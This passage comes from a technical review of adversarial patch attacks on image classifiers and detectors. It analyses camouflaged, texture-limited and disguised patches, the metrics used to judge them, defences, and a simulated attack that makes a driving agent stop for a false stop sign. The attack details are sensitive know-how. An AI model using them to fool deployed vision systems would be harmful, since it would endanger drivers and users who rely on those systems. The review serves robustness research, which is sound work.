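The search is also slow, at about 440 seconds per image in the standard setting. Tripling the number of circles to 300 made it slower and did not improve the results, probably because the simple evolution strategy is poor at optimising 2,100 parameters at once.

### What a distance of 0.08 means

The paper's algorithm computes an ordinary L2 norm with no stated scaling, but the published distances can't be ordinary norms. A norm of 0.08 spread evenly over 4,800 values would change each by about 0.3/255, which is less than one step in an 8-bit file, so rounding would erase the patch. The Patch-RS figure of 0.67 is even less plausible as an ordinary norm, because Patch-RS repaints 4,800 values and moving just two mid-grey values to black or white already gives a norm of 0.71.

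One plausible explanation is that the figures are root-mean-square changes, meaning the L2 norm divided by √4,800 (about 69). CamoPatch's patches on ResNet-50 would then differ from the original by about 20/255 per value and have a plain L2 norm of 5.5, compared with 46 for Patch-RS.

The paper's other distance measure, the absolute difference between the patch and the covered area, is inconsistent with this reading. It averages 0.10 for CamoPatch on ResNet-50, but a mean absolute difference can't exceed the root-mean-square difference over the same values, which would be 0.08 here. If 0.08 were a mean *squared* difference, the contradiction would disappear, but Patch-RS's 0.67 would then imply a typical change of 0.82 per value, and a mid-grey value can change by at most 0.5.

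The scaling doesn't affect the ranking of the attacks, but it does affect the size of the gap. For the figures 0.67 and 0.08, the ratio between the L2 norms is about eight if the figures are proportional to the norm, and about three if they are proportional to its square. Neither figure can be compared with norms from another paper without recomputing it from the images. The examples in the paper's opening illustration are also better than typical, with distances of 0.01 and 0.014 against averages of 0.07 to 0.15.

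Even a well-defined L2 distance does not determine the largest change to any single value. Under the root-mean-square reading, 0.08 could mean that every value changed by 20/255, or that 123 of the 4,800 values changed by half the brightness range and the rest did not change, which would leave a visible speck. Unlike a minimum-L2 search, a fixed L-infinity bound rules out such a speck.

CamoPatch's distances are also upper limits on the smallest change that works. With access to the gradient, Fu and colleagues reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 5.9% by changing 1,024 pixels by at most 16/255. The two tests used different images, and Fu and colleagues' four separate tiles are easier to place well than CamoPatch's single square. Still, the result suggests that an attacker with the gradient could make a fainter patch than CamoPatch does.

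### Averages and success curves

The distances that a minimum-norm attack records are enough to plot its success rate against the budget ε. Williams and Li published only average distances over successful attacks, so their results don't show how often CamoPatch would succeed under a limit of, say, 0.05.

A fixed-budget attack can produce the same curve if the attacker searches for the smallest ε at which it succeeds on each image. Cinà and colleagues ran this search with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. On CIFAR-10 in the L2 norm, it tied with the best attack designed to minimise the perturbation. The same search would turn masked PGD into a minimum-norm patch attack.

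Averaging the distance over successful attacks only can also make a better attack look worse. When Williams and Li replaced simulated annealing with plain random search, success against the adversarially trained WideResNet fell from 87% to 83%, and the average distance fell from 0.14 to 0.11. They think annealing succeeded on harder images that needed larger changes, which raised the average.

Under CamoPatch, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept only 6.0% accuracy, compared with 10.0% for the ordinary ResNet-50. However, the attack had to move almost twice as far from the original pixels to fool the adversarially trained model. Adversarial training didn't help if the budget limits only area, but it might make the model more robust if the budget also tightly limits distance. Plotting attack success against the distance limit for each model would settle the question.

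Camouflage can't defeat a certified guarantee, so it doesn't explain PatchGuard's accuracy of 3.2%. Most likely, the 40 × 40 patch was larger than the size PatchGuard was set for, or PatchGuard could certify hardly any of these images. Patch-RS's garish patches left accuracy nearly as low, at 5.8%. Defences that look for unusual pixels, however, have less to find in a blended patch.

### Later attacks

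*IAP* later extended the idea, reporting that an invisible patch can make a classifier output a chosen label, which is harder than causing any wrong label. It also accounts for how visible a change would be at each location. It names Brown and colleagues' patch, Karmon and colleagues' patch, GDPA and masked PGD as rival attacks, but not CamoPatch, so the comparison doesn't show whether *IAP* or CamoPatch needs the smaller change.

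MohajerAnsari and colleagues cite CamoPatch as an earlier camouflage attack but don't rerun it. One version of their PatchBandit attack on object detectors adds a penalty for conspicuous patches. With YOLOv5, this version succeeded on 78.4% of images, against 77.5% for the standard version, with the same median area. The comparison doesn't measure how visible the patches were, so the penalty may have changed them very little, and the results don't show that camouflage leaves the attack equally effective.

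### Reuse and printing

A camouflaged patch is made for one image. Its colours match one region, and the small differences that fool the model were chosen to work with the rest of that image. Suppose a patch blends into a pale wall with brightness 0.7. On asphalt with brightness 0.3, it would differ from its surroundings by about 0.4 per pixel value, making it as easy to see as any other sticker. It would probably also stop fooling the model, because Karmon and colleagues' single-image patches failed after moving by one pixel.

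Qian and colleagues made perturbations on VGG-19 and tested the same altered images on ResNet-50. Their faint perturbations fooled ResNet-50 68% of the time, compared with 25% for Brown and colleagues' patch and 36% for Karmon and colleagues'. An attacker may therefore not need access to the target model, though they still need the exact image.

Because the method needs the image, only an attacker who can edit the file after the camera has recorded it and before the model reads it can use it. Someone who can do that can usually edit the whole picture, and whole-image noise with a very small L2 norm can fool an undefended model. Williams and Li argue that smaller changes make patches more applicable in the real world, but their tests alter image files. They also argue that minimum distances help to measure a model's robustness, and this argument doesn't depend on such an attacker existing.

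Printing makes a patch harder to camouflage because it has to reproduce both the surface it covers and the slight differences that fool the model. Printing and camera errors may be as large as those differences. An ordinary patch can use strong contrasts that survive such errors, and the attacker can optimise it over many simulated views. Making a camouflaged patch similarly robust would use up some of its small pixel budget.

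MohajerAnsari and colleagues' patches are also made for single images, but they have no limit on pixel changes. In a small trial with printed patches, one changed a detector's top label for a bicycle from "bicycle" (0.95 confidence) to "motorbike" (0.36). Patches could also work on new objects and from new viewpoints. This suggests that a patch made for one image can sometimes be used elsewhere, and that low contrast may be the greater obstacle for camouflaged patches. *CAPGen* (2024) recolours an effective pattern with colours from the surroundings instead of matching individual pixels, so the patch suits a place and not just one photograph of it.

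## Limits that vary with local texture

CamoPatch's distance ignores texture, but texture affects which changes people notice. A shift of 8/255 can leave visible speckle on the sky and be invisible among leaves. A single ε therefore either allows obvious marks on the sky or forbids changes to the leaves that nobody would notice. Several researchers have tried limits that depend on the texture around each pixel to avoid this problem.

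### Measuring how visible a change is

Small changes are harder to see in busy surroundings, an effect that vision researchers call contrast masking. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) illustrated this in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* by changing ten pixels of a photograph by the same amount in two places. The changes are hard to find on a cluttered desk but easy to see on a black bag.

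They define a pixel's sensitivity as 1/SD, where SD is the standard deviation of the nine values in the 3 × 3 block around it. The distance between the original and altered images is the sum, over all pixels, of the size of each pixel's change times its sensitivity.

The table shows this calculation for the middle pixel of three invented blocks. The last two rows are for a later variant of the formula.

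| | Sky | Foliage | Vertical edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 |
| Middle row | 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 |
| Bottom row | 0.70, 0.69, 0.70 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 |
| SD of all nine values | 0.0067 | 0.245 | 0.283 |
| Sensitivity (1/SD) | 150 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Smaller of middle-row SD and middle-column SD | 0.0082 | 0.245 | 0 |
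| Square root of that (σ) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 |

In the sky block, four of the nine values differ from the mean by 0.01, so the standard deviation is √(4 × 0.01²/9) = 0.0067. In the foliage block, six values differ from the mean by 0.3, so the standard deviation is √(6 × 0.3²/9) = 0.245. Changing the middle pixel by 8/255 adds 4.7 to the distance in the sky block but only 0.13 in the foliage block.

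The formula exaggerates how large a change texture can hide. Its two sensitivities differ by a factor of 37, so a change of 8/255 in the sky would count the same as one of 294/255 in the foliage, which is more than the whole range from black to white. It also fails in flat areas, such as the black background of an MNIST digit, where the SD is zero and the sensitivity is infinite.

Luo and colleagues' attack repeatedly picks the 20 pixels that help most relative to their sensitivity and changes each by 0.01. On CIFAR-10, its average distance was 52, compared with 92 for JSMA, an older attack that pushes a few pixels to their maximum. This comparison can't show that the distance matches human vision, because the attack was built to keep that distance low. Luo and colleagues give example images as evidence about visibility but report no experiment with viewers.

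### Hard caps from local texture

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses local texture to set a hard limit for each pixel. Croce and Hein wanted to protect straight edges as well as flat areas, because a speck on a clean edge stands out. Luo and colleagues' formula instead protects the vertical edge in the table least, giving it the lowest sensitivity of the three blocks.

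For each pixel, Croce and Hein compute the standard deviation of the pixel and its two neighbours along the row, then do the same along the column. σ is the square root of the smaller value. On a vertical edge, the column doesn't vary, so σ is zero. The attack can still change pixels on a clean diagonal edge, where both the row and the column vary.

In a colour image, a pixel value x can become (1 + λσ)·x, where λ lies between −κ and κ, so the cap on the change is κσx. With κ = 0.4, the value used for CIFAR-10, the cap is about 6/255 for the sky pixel and 25/255 for the foliage pixel. The foliage pixel can therefore change about four times as much as the sky pixel, a more plausible ratio than 37. A pixel's three colour values share one λ, so the pixel mostly becomes lighter or darker and keeps roughly the same colour.

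The caps force the attacker to spread the changes over more pixels. In one example, the attack without caps needed to change only 0.04% of the pixels, but the changes were easy to see, while the capped attack changed 2.7% of the pixels with no visible trace. Capped attacks succeeded on 50–70% of images against ordinary models. Both attacks changed scattered pixels rather than a patch.

### How IAP places and updates a patch

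*IAP*, by Dutta and Zhang, applies the same idea to patches. The attacker has full access to the classifier and wants it to output a chosen label. The attack defines a pixel's sensitivity as 1/(σ + c), where σ is Croce and Hein's measure averaged over the colour channels and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

IAP first chooses a position for the patch. It uses Grad-CAM, as Qian and colleagues did, to map how much each part of the image contributes to the correct label. For every possible position, IAP divides each pixel's Grad-CAM value by its sensitivity and adds up the results inside the patch, then picks the position with the highest total. Suppose the Grad-CAM value is 0.9 in the sky and 0.3 in the foliage. Ignoring c, each sky pixel scores 0.9 × 0.09 ≈ 0.08 and each foliage pixel scores 0.3 × 0.49 ≈ 0.15. The patch goes in the foliage, although the foliage contributes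 only a third as much to the correct label.

The patch starts as an exact copy of what it covers. The loss then has three terms, which raise the probability of the target label, lower that of the correct label, and penalise the average change weighted by sensitivity. At each step, every value in the patch changes according to

new value = old value × (1 − η·g·(σ + c))

where η is the step size and g is the gradient averaged over the three colour channels. The factor in brackets is the same for all three channels. If it is 0.9, an orange pixel with values (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (0.72, 0.36, 0.18), which is a darker shade of the same orange. Dutta and Zhang describe this as changing each channel by the same amount, but the formula changes each by the same proportion. Subtracting 0.08 from every channel would give (0.72, 0.32, 0.12), a more saturated colour.

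Because the factor also contains σ, one step moves a foliage pixel about five times as far, relative to its brightness, as a sky pixel with the same gradient. The attack stops when the classifier gives the target label with 90% confidence, or after 1,000 steps. If it fails, it can restart up to three times, each time with a new step size. The attack takes about 19 seconds per image on average with Swin Transformer Base, one of the four classifiers tested.

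### What SSIM and LPIPS measure

Dutta and Zhang judge visibility mainly with two similarity scores. SSIM compares two images in small windows, looking at average brightness, contrast and how closely the patterns match. When the average brightness is equal, the score for a window is

SSIM = (2·covariance + C) / (variance of the first + variance of the second + C)

where C is a small constant, usually 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1. The overall score averages the windows.

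Suppose an attack adds random noise that is uncorrelated with the image and has a standard deviation of 8/255. The formula gives 0.50 for the sky block and 0.99 for the foliage block. SSIM therefore has contrast masking built in, and an attack that puts its changes in textured areas will score well whether or not people notice the changes.

LPIPS passes both images through a pretrained neural network and compares their features at several layers. Its developers fitted the feature weights to people's judgements about which of two distorted images looked closer to an original. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a more noticeable difference. Because LPIPS is fitted to human judgements, it is better evidence than SSIM here, but those judgements concerned ordinary distortions more than adversarial ones, which can affect a network's features in unusual ways.

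Because whole-image scores can hide a conspicuous patch, the scores below all come from inside the patch.

### IAP's results

Dutta and Zhang tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, with "toaster" as the target label. The patches were 84 × 84 pixels, or 14% of the image. The main comparison was with masked PGD at a bound of 16/255:

| Classifier | Masked PGD: success | Masked PGD: LPIPS | Masked PGD: SSIM | IAP: success | IAP: LPIPS | IAP: SSIM |
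|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 0.24 | 0.79 | 99.5% | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| VGG16 | 96.5% | 0.32 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Swin Transformer Tiny | 98.8% | 0.19 | 0.80 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| Swin Transformer Base | 70.5% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 99.4% | 0.07 | 0.97 |

IAP succeeds more often on all four models and scores better on both measures, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to masked PGD, which uses the same ε for every image. Masked PGD had a 97.8% success rate on ResNet-50, so a smaller ε would probably have been enough for many images and would have made the patches fainter. Searching for the smallest ε that works on each image, as Cinà and colleagues did for whole-image attacks, would better test whether texture-based limits beat a uniform one.

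The update rule accounts for most of the invisibility. When Dutta and Zhang replaced it with Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts each colour channel separately, success on Swin Transformer Base rose from 99.4% to 100%, but SSIM fell from 0.97 to 0.13. The sensitivity-weighted penalty in the loss had almost no effect. In separate runs, LPIPS was 0.111 without the penalty and between 0.108 and 0.110 with it. The update rule both preserves colour and takes smaller steps in flat areas, and the Adam comparison removes both features at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

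Invisible patches, like the faint patches in the previous section, also get much of their strength from their large area. At 2% of the image, a common size in other studies, the success rate on Swin Transformer Base fell to 72.2%, with an LPIPS of 0.41 and an SSIM of 0.64. By these scores, the small IAP patch is more visible than the large masked PGD patch, although scores for regions of different sizes aren't strictly comparable. At 4% of the image, the success rate was 90.7% and SSIM was 0.78.

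A black-box version of IAP prepares the patch on a different model, then refines it with up to 12,000 queries to the target model. It caused a wrong label on 89–97% of images, depending on the classifier. CamoPatch did about as well with a similar number of queries, although its patch had less than a quarter of the area and was not first prepared on another model.

### The argument against a magnitude bound

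IAP has no ε. Its only hard limits are the size of the patch and the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Dutta and Zhang argue that earlier invisible patches were limited to untargeted attacks because producing a chosen label takes larger changes than a tight bound permits. They call unbounded perturbations "essential" for targeted attacks and recommend putting large changes where people are unlikely to notice them.

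Their results only partly support this. Masked PGD produced the target label on at least 96.5% of images with three of the four classifiers despite its bound. The bound reduced success more clearly on Swin Transformer Base, and in a face recognition test with ResNet-50, where masked PGD succeeded 67% of the time and IAP 95%. A uniform bound of 16/255 can therefore make a targeted attack harder, but does not usually prevent it. The experiments also didn't include a bound that varies with texture, which might allow large enough changes for the attack to succeed without permitting visible marks.

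Leaving out the bound makes IAP hard to compare with other attacks. Its five similarity scores don't include a pixel norm, so they don't measure its largest changes. The maximum number of steps partly takes the place of a bound. With patches covering 6% of the image, increasing it from 500 to 3,500 raised success from 86.0% to 98.6% and lowered SSIM from 0.87 to 0.83. But a limit of 1,000 optimiser steps doesn't define a set of perturbations that a defender could train against or try to certify.

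Dutta and Zhang also acknowledge that the update does not account for changes to neighbouring pixels, so a single pixel can end up unnaturally bright or dark. A hard cap on each pixel would limit this.

### The human study

Dutta and Zhang also asked 28 people to look for the patches. Each person saw 20 pairs of images, each showing a clean original beside a patched copy. Ten of the copies had a masked PGD patch and ten had an IAP patch. Participants could answer that the left image, the right image, both, or neither looked adversarial. On average, they identified the altered image in 94.5% of the masked PGD pairs and 4.2% of the IAP pairs.

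The gap is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 28 participants. A bigger limitation is the narrow range of people and images. All the participants had a background in machine learning and 82% knew about adversarial examples, so they were probably better than most people at spotting such patches. They also saw the original image alongside, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. Both points strengthen the finding that IAP's patches are hard to see.

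Two features of the design, however, may have lowered the detection rate. Participants who had just seen obvious masked PGD patches may have judged the fainter ones clean by comparison. They could also answer "both clean" whenever they were unsure, so 4.2% doesn't mean they could see nothing. If they had been forced to choose left or right, guessing would have produced a score of 50%, and any score above that would have shown how much they could detect.

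The result for masked PGD matters for other studies as well, since people nearly always spotted its large patches despite the bound of 16/255.

### A global limit with a cap for each value

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, define a threat model that could express texture-based limits exactly. For an image x with D colour values, a perturbation δ must satisfy three conditions:

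- |δᵢ| ≤ Eᵢ for every value i
- (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_D|) / D ≤ b
- every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

The first condition gives each value its own cap, Eᵢ. The second limits the L1 norm divided by D, which is the average change over the whole image. Shirian and Vadaei set b to 4/255.

They draw each pixel's cap at random, regardless of local texture, from a normal distribution with a mean of 12/255 and a standard deviation of 2/255, and cut off the extremes. Nearly all the caps lie between 6/255 and 18/255, and a pixel in smooth sky is as likely to get a high cap as one in leaves.

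For a 224 × 224 image, the average limit permits a total L1 norm of 2,361, just below the 2,400 of the 40 × 40 patch with a shift of 0.5 in the earlier example. The caps are much stricter for patches of this size. With caps averaging 12/255, a 40 × 40 patch can have an L1 norm of only about 226, less than a tenth of what the average limit permits. The average limit starts to matter only when a patch covers about a third of the image.

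The paper is mainly about how an attacker should use this budget. Its attack computes which pixels most affect the score for the correct label, then adds a reward for changing pixels of above-average influence and a penalty for changing the rest. On ten models built to resist attacks, its success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than that of the best of three standard attacks under the same limits. The largest gain was from 37.2% to 54.9%. The changes were also more visible, with average LPIPS on ImageNet rising from about 0.042 to 0.051. These success rates aren't the worst case, since an adapted L1 version of APGD did better on all three models in a separate comparison, reaching 69.0% against 36.0% on one of them.

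Replacing the random caps with a uniform cap of 12/255 left attack success unchanged in both control tests, at 19.6% on CIFAR-10 and 36.8% on ImageNet, as one would expect if the random caps carry no information about the image. The result provides little evidence about caps that depend on the image. Shirian and Vadaei also didn't test patches, since they let every attack change the whole image. The same formula could describe a texture-limited patch if Eᵢ were set to Croce and Hein's caps inside the patch and to zero elsewhere.

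Anyone who runs that test should apply the caps during the search rather than trim the result afterwards. Shirian and colleagues compared the two methods in their related study, which used a uniform cap. With a cap of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, one attack succeeded on 91.9% of images when the cap applied throughout the search and on 3.8% when they trimmed the result of an uncapped search. Trimming removes the largest changes without compensating for them elsewhere, so it can make a model look far more robust than it is.

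They also found that a uniform cap of 4/255 cut LPIPS by 68% for an L1 attack on ResNet-50, though they caution that a lower LPIPS doesn't prove that people can't see the changes.

### Training and certifying under non-uniform bounds

A defender can train against texture-based caps by changing one step of PGD. Instead of clipping every value to within the same ε of the original, the trainer clips each value to its own cap, computed from the clean training image. Croce and Hein did this for scattered pixels and compared the result with other kinds of adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images under the strongest attack of each type:

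| Attacks used in training | Up to 100 pixels, texture caps | Up to 10 pixels, no caps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 2.2% |
| L-infinity | 50.4% | 10.8% |
| L2 | 53.2% | 13.8% |
| Few pixels, no caps | 34.6% | 46.0% |
| Few pixels, texture caps | 62.8% | 5.6% |

Training with texture-based limits gave the best protection against attacks that followed those limits, but almost none against attacks that didn't. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.4% to 76.2%. A model trained only on texture-limited patches would probably also fail against an ordinary garish patch.

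Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, give a more general way to write such budgets. They replace the usual condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with

‖Ω·δ‖ ≤ ε

where Ω is a matrix that weights the changes before the norm measures them. If Ω contains only one weight per input value, a larger weight means a tighter limit on that value. With the L1 norm and sensitivities as the weights, the left side becomes Luo and colleagues' distance. Other matrices can limit combinations of values, for example to prevent changes that would break the usual correlations in the data.

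Erdemir and colleagues worked on detecting malware, credit risk and spam rather than on images. In these areas, some changes to the input are unrealistic or would stop a malicious file from working. They derived the weights from correlations in the data, the importance of each feature, or knowledge of what an attacker can change. Training with these weights protected the models better against realistic attacks than training with uniform budgets at about the same average L2 distortion. They also adapted two certification methods to the weighted budgets and report better guarantees than with uniform ones.

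One of their settings resembles a patch mask. Attackers who pad a Windows program with extra bytes affect only three groups of features, so the trainer perturbed only those groups. But the groups are the same for every file, whereas a patch can appear anywhere in an image. Most of the weights they use are also fixed for a whole data set, while texture caps must be recomputed for each image.

Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, certify a separate range for each input value around a given data point. Their method searches for the ranges that enclose the largest volume in which the model's answer can't change, and this volume is larger than with uniform ranges. A larger volume doesn't guarantee more protection against a particular attack. With two pixels, ranges of ±0.05 and ±0.4 enclose twice the area of ±0.1 and ±0.1, but they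 cover only half as much change to the first pixel. The ranges also depend on which changes leave the model's answer the same, and these may differ from the changes people overlook. To guarantee robustness to texture-limited changes, the certified range would have to be at least as large as the texture cap at every pixel the attacker can change.

A defender can also learn the budget from examples. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a generative model to produce altered versions of an image and defines the permitted perturbations as the range of its outputs. The defender can then train a classifier against the worst of them. The permitted changes depend on the image, as they do with texture caps. The CIFAR-10 experiments cover common corruptions such as blur.

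None of these four studies tested its defence on patches. Area-only certificates such as PatchCleanser's already cover texture-limited patches of the certified size, so the open question is whether a defender could certify many more images by assuming that the patch also stays within the texture limits.

### When the image is already altered

Researchers can compute texture caps from the clean image during training or evaluation. A deployed system receives only an input image that an attacker may have changed. If the system computes the caps from that image, the attacker can influence them.

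In a stretch of sky where every value is exactly 0.7, the standard deviation (SD) is zero, so Croce and Hein's rule permits no change. Suppose an attacker breaks the rule by adding a checkerboard that moves alternate pixels up and down by 15/255. In the altered image, the SD of each pixel and its two neighbours is about 0.055, so σ is about 0.24. With κ = 0.4, the recomputed caps are about 15/255 for the darker pixels and 18/255 for the lighter ones. The forbidden change now falls within the limits because the checkerboard added the texture that raised them.

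The attacker can also make the caps too small. Painting a flat colour over foliage reduces σ to zero there, so a defence that checks only changes within the recomputed caps checks no changes to those pixels. The original image then lies outside the set of images it checks, and the model could give the original a different label even if the guarantee holds for that set.

Caps computed from pixels well away from the patch would avoid both problems, but the defender doesn't know where the patch is. Estimating the original texture from the surroundings would also be unreliable where the image changes abruptly, such as at the line between sky and trees.

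## Patches that imitate a chosen picture, palette or pattern

An attacker who doesn't know what a patch will cover can't match it to the pixels underneath, but can still make it look like something harmless, such as a flower, a tie-dye print or camouflage cloth. The budget then limits the patch's difference from this reference, which is a poor measure of how much the patch changes the image.

### Disguise distance

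Let r be the reference picture. The disguise distance is ‖p − r‖, the norm of the difference between patch and reference. The perturbation is still m·(p − x), the difference from the covered area. Here are both for a patch of three grey pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered area, x | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reference, r | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Patch, p | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
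| Difference from the reference | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Difference from the covered area | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.55 |

In L-infinity, the disguise distance is 0.05 and the perturbation is 0.65. In L2 they are 0.09 and 0.85.

By the triangle inequality, the size of the perturbation differs from ‖r − x‖, the distance between the reference and the covered area, by at most the disguise distance. In the example, ‖r − x‖ is 0.93 in L2, so tightening the disguise budget pushes the perturbation's size towards 0.93 rather than zero. A perfect copy of the reference would change this image slightly more than the patch does.

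A model's guarantee against L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 does not apply to a patch that stays within 8/255 of a picture of a flower, unless the patch covers that same picture.

Making a patch resemble a reference image restricts the attacker. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05 around the reference, each pixel value can vary over at most a tenth of its full range.

### Brown and colleagues' disguised patches

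The first paper on universal patches, by Brown and colleagues, describes two ways to disguise a patch. One is the limit mentioned earlier, ‖p − p_orig‖∞ < ε, where p_orig is the starting image. For the other, which they tested, they minimised the L2 distance between the patch and a tie-dye pattern, and used a mask to cut the patch into the shape of a peace sign. The L2 term is a penalty with no fixed limit, so the patch can differ from the pattern by any amount if the attack gains enough strength to offset the penalty.

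The original paper reports that the disguised patch keeps "much of its power". According to the sizes Karmon and colleagues gave, the disguised patch had to cover 35% of the image to match the success of an undisguised patch covering 10%, or about 3.5 times the area. The original paper doesn't give the disguised patch's final distance from the tie-dye pattern, so it's unclear how close a resemblance this extra area achieved. The peace-sign shape may also account for part of the increase.

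### A flower that resembles a stop sign

A recent attack on self-driving cars uses the same kind of L2 term. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, put patches on pedestrians' T-shirts in CARLA, a driving simulator, to make a car stop for a stop sign that isn't there. Their loss is

total loss = attack loss + k·‖p − r‖₂

where r is a picture of a red camellia and k sets the weight of the disguise. They trained the patch on YOLOv5, a detector they could access, and then tested it on a different model, the driving agent Simlingo.

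On YOLOv5, the patch produced a false stop sign in 32.57% of tests and the unaltered camellia in 0.66%. The adversarial changes clearly mattered there, but the driving tests are less clear. One pedestrian never stopped the car. Two pedestrians, each wearing half of the picture and walking at about the car's speed, gave these results:

| On the two T-shirts | Runs in which the car stopped for a false stop sign |
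|---|---|
| Adversarial camellia | 5 of 10 |
| Unaltered camellia | 3 of 10 |
| No picture | 1 of 10 |

The samples are too small to distinguish the three conditions. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.65 for five stops against three, and about 0.14 for five against one. Simlingo's reports don't favour the adversarial version either. The ratio of stop signs to pedestrians in them was about 26 to 1 with the unaltered flower and about 14 to 1 with the adversarial one.

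The choice of reference probably explains much of this. A mountain scene gave poor results as a disguise, so the researchers switched to a camellia because its colour and shape resemble a stop sign. That choice seems to conflict with their statement that a good disguise shouldn't resemble the target class. When the reference already pushes the model towards the target, a patch with a small disguise distance can still be a strong attack. Only a test of the plain reference shows how much the adversarial changes add.

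Area mattered more than disguise in these tests. The patch stopped the car when it replaced the face of a real stop sign, and when the researchers enlarged a pedestrian until the patch was as big as a stop sign. It failed at normal T-shirt size, so the researchers split it between two people.

### Generated patches that stay close to a seed

*Seeing Isn't Believing* trains a neural network to turn a seed picture into an adversarial patch. The loss has three terms. One raises the probability of the target label, one penalises the L2 distance between the patch and the seed, and one penalises the distance between their features in VGG16, a frozen image classifier. The feature term allows small shifts in colour or position as long as the patch keeps the same textures and shapes.

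*Seeing Isn't Believing* calls the method context-aware. The attack uses the scene to choose the patch's location, which is the peak of a Grad-CAM map from a separate ResNet-50. Neither similarity term compares the patch with the scene, so the loss makes the patch match its surroundings only if the seed already does.

Placement had a large effect. A 32 × 32 patch, covering 2% of the image, fooled ResNet-50 in 97.75% of tests at the Grad-CAM peak and in about 5% at the centre or a random place. On the vision transformer ViT-B/32, however, a patch of that size worked better at the centre, where it succeeded 98% of the time, than at the Grad-CAM peak, where it succeeded 33% of the time.

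The paper also removed terms from the loss to see what each contributes. These are the results with Grad-CAM placement:

| Terms in the loss | Any wrong label | Target label |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 73.84% | 71.55% |
| Both similarity terms, no attack | 55.67% | 29.08% |
| All three | 99.99% | 99.98% |

Removing the disguise restriction can't weaken the best possible patch. Disguise appears to help the attack here, so the attack-only training must have stopped well short of its optimum, and the comparison can't be used to measure how much disguise weakens the attack.

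The middle row, which has no attack term, is just as odd. If the patch didn't affect which of the 1,000 labels the model chose, the target label should appear in about 0.1% of tests. It appears in 29%, which suggests that the seeds already biased the model towards the target, much as the camellia did. The figures also conflict with the paper's main results. For what appears to be the same model and patch size, the full method's success rate at the image centre is 99.89% in one place and 79.89% in the other.

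### Voronoi patterns in a fixed palette

A palette is a different kind of budget that limits which colours a patch may use but not how they are arranged. Military camouflage works this way, and a short list of colours is easier to print or dye accurately than millions of shades.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) also restricts how the colours are arranged. A Voronoi diagram divides a surface into cells around seed points, with each location belonging to the cell of its nearest point. The attack gives each of 256 points a fixed colour from a camouflage palette and moves only the points. It blends the colours using weights that fall very steeply with distance, which allows gradient-based optimisation of the points while keeping each cell almost flat in colour. The attacker adjusts 512 coordinates instead of the 196,608 pixel values in a 256 × 256 pattern.

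The result always looks like angular "splinter" camouflage, and there is no disguise distance to set. The study compared the optimised patterns with unoptimised Voronoi patterns in the same colours, which isolates the effect of moving the points. When the patterns covered the clothes of computer-generated people, the YOLOv10 detector's average precision (AP) was 0.59–0.70 with the unoptimised patterns and 0.26–0.29 with the optimised ones. The "Night 1" palette had the largest drop, from 0.70 to 0.26.

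Patterns trained and tested as squares pasted onto people in photographs lowered AP far less, from 0.45 to 0.39–0.42. Covering more of the person doesn't fully explain the gap, because the same patterns lowered AP by only 0.06–0.08 when they covered the clothes instead. The training images and the way the attack applied the pattern during training must also have mattered.

### Recolouring a pattern to suit its background

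*CAPGen* takes its palette from the place where the patch will go. It uses K-means clustering to sort the pixels in photographs of the scene into three groups of similar colours, and takes the centre of each group as a base colour. Each patch pixel has an adjustable score for each base colour, and its final colour is a weighted mix of the base colours. The weights are proportional to the scores raised to the tenth power, so the colour with the highest score dominates. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the first colour 99.4% of the weight.

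Training a new patch for each scene takes time, so *CAPGen* also tries keeping the pattern of an existing patch and swapping its colours. The existing patch was AdvPatch, which had no colour restrictions. The test measured mean average precision, counting a detected box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least 50%. The patch covered 25% of each person's bounding box, and the figures average six detectors:

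| Patch | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Plain grey | 81.84 |
| Random arrangement of three colours | 82.38 |
| Arrangement trained in those three colours | 48.04 |
| AdvPatch's pattern in those three colours | 22.92 |
| AdvPatch in its own colours | 19.58 |

Recolouring weakened the attack by only 3.3 points, or 6.5 with a second set of colours. *CAPGen* concludes that pattern matters more than colour. The second and fourth rows support this, because they use the same colours but the random arrangement is no more effective than a grey patch.

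The paper relies more on the third and fourth rows, which are weaker evidence. Training in three colours could have found the recoloured patch, so a perfect search would have done at least as well. The 48.04 therefore reflects a poor search, not a limit of those colours. The researchers also picked the test colours at random rather than from a scene, and they include a vivid green and a purple. Three similar shades of snow would give the pattern much less contrast.

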